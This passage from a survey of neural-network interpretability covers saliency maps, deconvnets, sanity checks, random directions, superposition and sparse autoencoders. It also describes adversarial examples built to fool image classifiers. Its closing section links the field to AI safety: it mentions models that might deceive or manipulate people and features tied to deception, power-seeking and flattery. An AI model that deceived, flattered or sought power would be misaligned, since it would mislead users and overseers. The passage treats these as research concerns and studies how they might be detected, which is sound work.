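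Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the test validated their other visualizations too. But three photographs are weak evidence, and covering a region can confirm where the important pattern is but not whether the deconvnet's image of it is accurate. The test also showed that the strongest feature need not determine the classification. In one of the photographs, of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the side, while the classification depended mostly on a wheel.

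Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network treats the same body part alike in different animals. They masked the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and noted which features rose and which fell. At layer 5, the average disagreement between dogs in these changes was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. At layer 7, the gap between face parts and random regions almost vanished. With only five dogs, the result is just a hint that the middle of the network matches up corresponding parts.

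### Class images and saliency maps

A month after Zeiler and Fergus, a group at Oxford used gradients to approach the same problem. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network similar to AlexNet and proposed two kinds of picture. One shows what the network associates with a class in general, and the other shows which pixels of a given photograph affect the score for a class.

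The first is activation maximization applied to the output layer. For a class c, the program looks for the image I that

maximizes S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the network's score for the class and λ determines how heavily large pixel values count against the image. This penalty replaces the fixed norm of 2009. For a linear score with weights (3, 4), the solution is the weight vector divided by 2λ, so λ = 5 gives (0.3, 0.4) and a smaller λ gives a more intense version of the same pattern. In a deep network, λ can affect the pattern as well.

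Le and colleagues needed a labelled test set to find their face neuron, but in a network trained with labels, the output unit for each class is known from the start. Each image made by maximizing the activation of one of these units tended to combine several aspects of the class's appearance.

Simonyan and colleagues maximized a class's score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. Raising its score to 3 lifts the probability to 0.88, but so does lowering the other score to 0. Maximizing the probability could therefore make the image look less like the other classes instead of more like the intended one. Simonyan and colleagues tried this too, and the images were less clear.

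The second method produces a saliency map. If the score were linear, S_c(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight in w would directly measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, but close to a given photograph I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

The vector w is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes it. Each pixel has three colour values and so three slopes, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them. If the slopes for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the pixel's saliency is 0.7. Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

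A saliency map shows how the score responds to small changes in the input, which can differ from the effect of removing a feature. Suppose a score rises with a feature x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the map leaves the feature dark, although deleting it would take the score from 1 to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this problem, gradient saturation, among the method's basic limitations. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score.

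Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps on the 2013 ImageNet localization task, which required entrants to name the object and draw a box around it. They treated the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object and the lowest 30% as samples of the background. A standard segmentation program then extended the object region to pixels of similar colour, since the map often covered only the most distinctive part. They drew the box around the largest connected region.

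The error was 46.4%. Their own 2012 entry, which had learned from location labels, scored 50.0% on the same data, and the 2013 winner scored 29.9%. This was a striking result for a method trained without bounding boxes, since it came within reach of supervised methods. The saliency maps were only partly responsible, because the segmentation program produced much of each object's outline, and a better classifier helps in a task that also requires naming the object correctly.

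The idea of explaining a decision by its gradient was a few years older. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of the class probability at the point being explained. For classifiers that give no probabilities, they fitted a smooth approximation and took its gradient. One of their examples separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species. Petal size mattered for both comparisons, but in opposite directions, because one species has smaller petals and the other larger. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would not have shown this difference. Simonyan and colleagues cite this work, and their contribution was to apply the idea to deep convolutional networks and large photographs.

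### Where the deconvnet and the gradient differ

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the two 2013 methods are nearly the same calculation. In the filtering step, backpropagation uses the same transposed filters as the deconvnet. In max pooling, it sends the gradient only to the position that held the maximum, which is the position a deconvnet switch records. The methods differ only at rectification, where backpropagation passes a value back if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes it back if the value itself is positive.

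In this example, two units had inputs of 2 and −1, and the signals arriving from above are −3 and 5. The table also includes guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014. It applies both conditions.

| Method | Passes a signal back if | Result for (−3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit's input was positive | (−3, 0) |
| Deconvnet | the signal is positive | (0, 5) |
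| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0) |

The first unit was on, and raising it would lower the final score. The gradient keeps this information, but the deconvnet discards it and so cannot show negative influence, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. The second unit was off, so a small change in its input would not have affected anything above it, but the deconvnet still passes back a 5.

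This difference greatly affects the pictures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, computed all three kinds of map for a photograph of a tabby cat, first for the network's top class and then for classes chosen at random. The gradient maps were noisy but changed a lot with the class. The deconvnet and guided maps were much cleaner but hardly changed.

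Their explanation is geometrical. In a network with random weights, a first-layer unit is on when its filter points less than 90 degrees away from the image patch it covers. When many such filters are added up with only positive multipliers, the parts perpendicular to the patch cancel, leaving the patch itself. Guided backpropagation does this, so it redraws the photograph whatever the class. The gradient mixes positive and negative multipliers, which leaves noise. The deconvnet includes filters whose units were off, so it would also give noise. But max pooling mostly selects units that were on, and the switches bring back part of the image.

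The proof covers random weights, and for trained networks Nie and colleagues rely more on experiments. Still, it casts doubt on the clarity of the 2013 reconstructions, since a dog's face may look sharp in a deconvnet picture partly because it was sharp in the photograph. Their test with different classes is less relevant to Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of convolutional layers, where a unit receives input from only a limited window of the image. The grey-square test had also at least confirmed the location in a few cases.

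### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this worry into a general test. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights of Google's Inception v3 with random ones, working down from the top layer in 17 stages, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize the labels, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

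The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a coarser method that weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even after all the weights were random. Two methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, exactly or approximately, gave mixed results. With signs included, their maps lost all correlation with the originals almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces rather similar pictures.

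They did not test the deconvnet, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) did in *When Explanations Lie*. The paper found that the deconvnet's maps do not depend on the parameters of the later layers. The same was true of guided backpropagation and several other methods with modified backward rules.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a method may highlight it for both a trained network and a random one, and similar maps don't show whether the method works. ImageNet photographs, with one large object in the middle, may have the same problem. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map should differ from the map for an untrained network. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The plain gradient and guided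 backpropagation both passed on these tasks. With the espresso and baboon, both methods highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves of the image for a random one.

Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model. Their examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether, but do not show that it depends on the weights as much as the gradient does. The choice of task also does not explain why the maps for different classes are nearly identical.

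These sanity checks may also be too easy to pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure random noise gets close to the best possible score on one of the similarity measures Adebayo and colleagues used. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass. When Binder and colleagues instead replaced the highest-ranked regions of an image with blurred copies and watched the network's output, guided backpropagation identified the important regions substantially better than the gradient. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It extends the geometrical argument to a wider family of methods and proposes reading such maps as the part of the input that the network uses, rather than as a score for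 each pixel. On that reading, a map can pick out the right regions and still change little when the network's weights are randomized.

### Gradient saliency in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the plain gradient, mostly for a quick first look and as a baseline for newer methods. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) treats it and integrated gradients as the two standard gradient methods, and tries to make the plain gradient's maps more stable by changing how the network is trained. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, which reduces the saturation problem. *GrAInS* (2025) applies both methods to the input tokens (pieces of text or image) of language and vision-language models, and finds integrated gradients more reliable.

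Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The brightest point of the plain saliency map fell inside the box around the object 82% of the time on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 65% of the time on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines information across them. A random point scores 61% because the objects are large and central, so the method barely beat chance on the transformer by this measure. A stricter measure is the share of the map's total brightness that falls within the object's exact outline. This was 0.44 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on ViT-B/16, against 0.18 for a random map. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph, placed the brightest point inside the box significantly more often, at 97% on ResNet-50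 and 85% on ViT-B/16. Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion method scored 95% and 76%, but took about 11 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for the plain saliency map.

A perfect score on this measure would not prove a map correct. If a network recognizes an animal partly by the grass around it, its map should highlight the grass, but this measure would count that as an error. The alternative is to alter the pixels a map marks as important and see whether the output changes, as the grey square did in 2013. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, found that the results depend on how much of the image is altered at a time, what replaces it and which class is measured. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, one common test of this kind could not distinguish any of the 11 methods it compared across all eight networks.

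## Single neurons against random directions, 2013 to 2026

Most early methods examined hidden units one at a time, on the assumption that a single unit is a natural place to look for meaning. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested that assumption. Its co-authors included Dumitru Erhan and Rob Fergus, who had helped develop activation maximization and the deconvnet.

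### The test with random directions

An image x produces a list of activations φ(x) in one layer. The inner product of two lists multiplies them number by number and adds the results. If e_i is the list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the inner product ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩ is the activation of unit i. Any other list of weights v gives a weighted sum of the units' activations, which is the activation along another direction. If single units are special, the images that maximize ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩ should have more in common than those that maximize ⟨φ(x), v⟩ for a random v.

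Szegedy and colleagues searched images that the networks had not trained on, using the MNIST test set for a digit network and the ImageNet validation set for AlexNet. For the digits, they printed the top images for four units and four random directions, with a caption for each. One unit was sensitive to a "lower round stroke", and one random direction to a "lower left loop". The AlexNet photographs also seemed to belong together, both for units and for random directions. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that most of the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. They compared this to word vectors, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words, where directions capture relations between words but single positions probably mean nothing.

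This is a strong conclusion to draw from a few rows of pictures, which Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye. They did not score the pictures or use raters who were unaware of which rows came from single units. Some rows in both groups also consisted mostly of one digit, and pictures of the same digit share strokes regardless of the direction used to select them.

### Adversarial examples

The paper's second finding concerned adversarial examples. Given an image x and a wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label to x + r. They approximated it by minimizing a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error for the wrong label. On AlexNet the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is less than two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, yet AlexNet classified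 every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich.

Some of these adversarial examples also fooled other networks. Digits altered to fool one network with two hidden layers caused a 20.3% error rate in another with layers half as wide. Larger random noise caused no errors in that second network.

The ostrich score can rise enough to change the network's classification while a person still sees the original object. Activation maximization without a regularizer can fail in the same way, but the test with random directions avoided this problem by choosing among real images.

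### How a mixture can look pure

Looking only at the top images can also hide what else a unit or direction responds to. Suppose a layer has two units, and photographs of dogs activate them at (9, 1) and photographs of wheels at (1, 9). The first unit responds mainly to dogs and the second mainly to wheels. The direction (0.8, 0.6) mixes them, giving dogs a score of 0.8 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 7.8 and wheels a score of 6.2. The top images for both this direction and the first unit are all dogs, so they don't show that the direction responds almost as strongly to wheels, while the first unit gives wheels a score of only 1.

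Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures and objects, most of them labelled pixel by pixel. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset, and took the regions above it as the unit's area. The score for a unit and a concept is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area that either covers. If a unit's area is 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 2,000, and 200 are in both, the score is 200/2,800, or about 0.07.

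A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a lenient standard, but the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, human raters accepted 71% of the resulting labels for units they considered interpretable, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer, which replaced each unit with a random mixture of all of them. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls.

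Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and found fewer interpretable units after rotation. When they retrained the upper layers of the places network, it reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% without rotation, so a network evidently does not need interpretable units to classify well.

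The same paper includes a real case much like the dogs and wheels. The top image patches for one random mixture that detected heads looked highly consistent, but the mixture scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit. This probably explains much of the disagreement with the 2013 result, which relied on top images alone. The score also gives no credit to a direction with a clear meaning that nobody labelled. The rotated layer still had a fifth as many concept detectors as before, so random directions were not meaningless.

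In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units. They gave no rates, and they chose the random directions they printed because those were interpretable. Some deliberate combinations of units worked well. For example, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced a black-and-white mosaic. But Olah and colleagues had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions in general.

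### Why the activation function matters

A symmetry argument can explain why single units should have any advantage over random directions. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked which changes to a layer the rest of the network can undo. If a layer only computes weighted sums, one can rotate its output and build the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights. The network then computes the same function with different units, so nothing in that function makes one set of units better than another.

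Rectification breaks this symmetry. Suppose two inputs give a pair of units the sums (1, −1) and (1, −2). Rectification turns both into (1, 0), so the next layer receives the same values for both inputs. If the sums are first rotated by a quarter turn, they become (1, 1) and (2, 1), which rectification leaves unchanged, so the difference between the inputs is preserved. Godfrey and colleagues showed that the only invertible linear changes that can be moved from before rectification to after it are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, neither of which mixes units. Bau and colleagues' rotation lost no information because they applied it after rectification.

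If this explanation is right, single units should lose their advantage in a layer without an activation function. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three ImageNet classifiers. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in a standard ResNet-50, which rectifies the output of each block of layers. It left the number about the same in a version trained without that rectification, and increased it in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point.

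The two networks without rectification had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so that number could not fall as far. Still, the result weakens the parallel Szegedy and colleagues drew with word vectors, which have no activation function, whereas AlexNet rectifies its hidden layers.

### More features than units

The symmetry argument explains why units might line up with meanings, but many don't. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows another that responds to dog noses and metal poles. The same paper describes a unit in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

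The most influential explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

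Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along A's direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting slightly more than 0.31 from every reading and rectifying leaves only A. But if A and C are present together, with B's direction between them, the reading is 0.62 for B and only 0.19 each for A and C, so the network detects only B, which is absent. Such errors are infrequent when features rarely occur together, and the network can represent three more features.

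On this account, a layer has more meaningful directions than units, and a random direction will usually mix several of them. Elhage and colleagues also found units in toy models that responded strongly to one feature and weakly to others. Such a unit's highest activations look pure and its lower ones look mixed, as in the example of dogs and wheels. They thought the resemblance to real language models was suggestive, but were unsure how much of the toy results would carry over.

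Black and colleagues doubt that directions are the right unit of description either. They multiplied all the activations in one layer of an image classifier by the same number, which changes their strength but not their direction. With enough scaling, the network classified a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah. They propose describing a network by regions of activation space instead, because a rectified network behaves like a linear function within each region. But there are extremely many regions, and they are harder to reason about than directions.

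### Learned features against neurons and random baselines

If superposition is right, researchers have to find the meaningful directions, and the most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant list, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for most features on any given input. Training minimizes the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the features' total activity. Google's 2012 network had a similar objective, but it learned from images and not from another network's activations.

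Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They checked whether the features just copied single units. For 82% of the features sampled from a smaller autoencoder, no unit in the earlier layers correlated with the feature above 0.3. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, describe 100 random features and 100 random units and use the descriptions to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features.

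Templeton and colleagues also set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction influences what the model writes, beyond being correlated with the topic. But comparing the features with single units doesn't show how well random directions would have done.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried several random baselines on the language models Gemma and Llama. In the baseline closest to the 2013 test, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature were set at random and never trained. A language model described a sample of these features, then used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a feature from passages that did not. About 30% of the random features scored above 0.7, where guessing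 would score 0.5, while features from a fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. As in image networks, random directions can seem interpretable, but less often than better-chosen ones.

Another baseline came much closer, averaging 0.88. It let the feature directions move during training but kept each within about 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), which leaves a feature plenty of room to turn towards something in the data. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance that one type of autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the looser baseline. They present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of sparse autoencoders as such, and their results support this.

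A different experiment raises more serious doubts about autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, chiefly the most common ones, though they reconstructed 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a layer's activations fairly well without finding the directions that produced them. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on identical data end up with different features.

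Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue for returning to single units. In a language model such as Llama 3.1 8B, each block contains a layer of units with an activation function, followed by weighted sums that form the block's output. Earlier comparisons with autoencoders used this output as the baseline. Arora and colleagues used the units instead and needed about a hundredth as many components to account for the model's behaviour. This fits the symmetry argument, because the output has no activation function of its own.

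Their main test was whether the model chose a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "the parents are". They kept the most influential units active and replaced the activations of all others with averages. With a better method of estimating each unit's influence, about 200 units were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. The same number of autoencoder features did no better.

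In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas. Changing the activation of one unit switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

Templeton and colleagues sampled units at random and found them hard to describe, while Arora and colleagues selected units for their influence on a particular task. Both results can be right, because a unit may have several meanings across all text and still have one clear role in fifty questions about state capitals. Single units also have a practical advantage because they are part of the network itself, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the activations and leaves an uninterpreted error. But even a circuit for one question can contain hundreds of units. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful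 descriptions.

### The question in AI safety research

Elhage and colleagues were interested in superposition largely because of AI safety. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers think of. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could begin to argue that it has no mechanism for deception, and they might also notice dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Listing the units would be enough if each had only one meaning, which is not the case under superposition. Superposition also makes simpler checks unreliable, because unrelated features can have overlapping directions and so look similar.

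Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and security flaws in code, and adjusting some of them changed the model's output. They warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features, since a model that can recognize a lie in a story needs some representation of lying. They also acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete, so a feature missing from it may still exist in the model.
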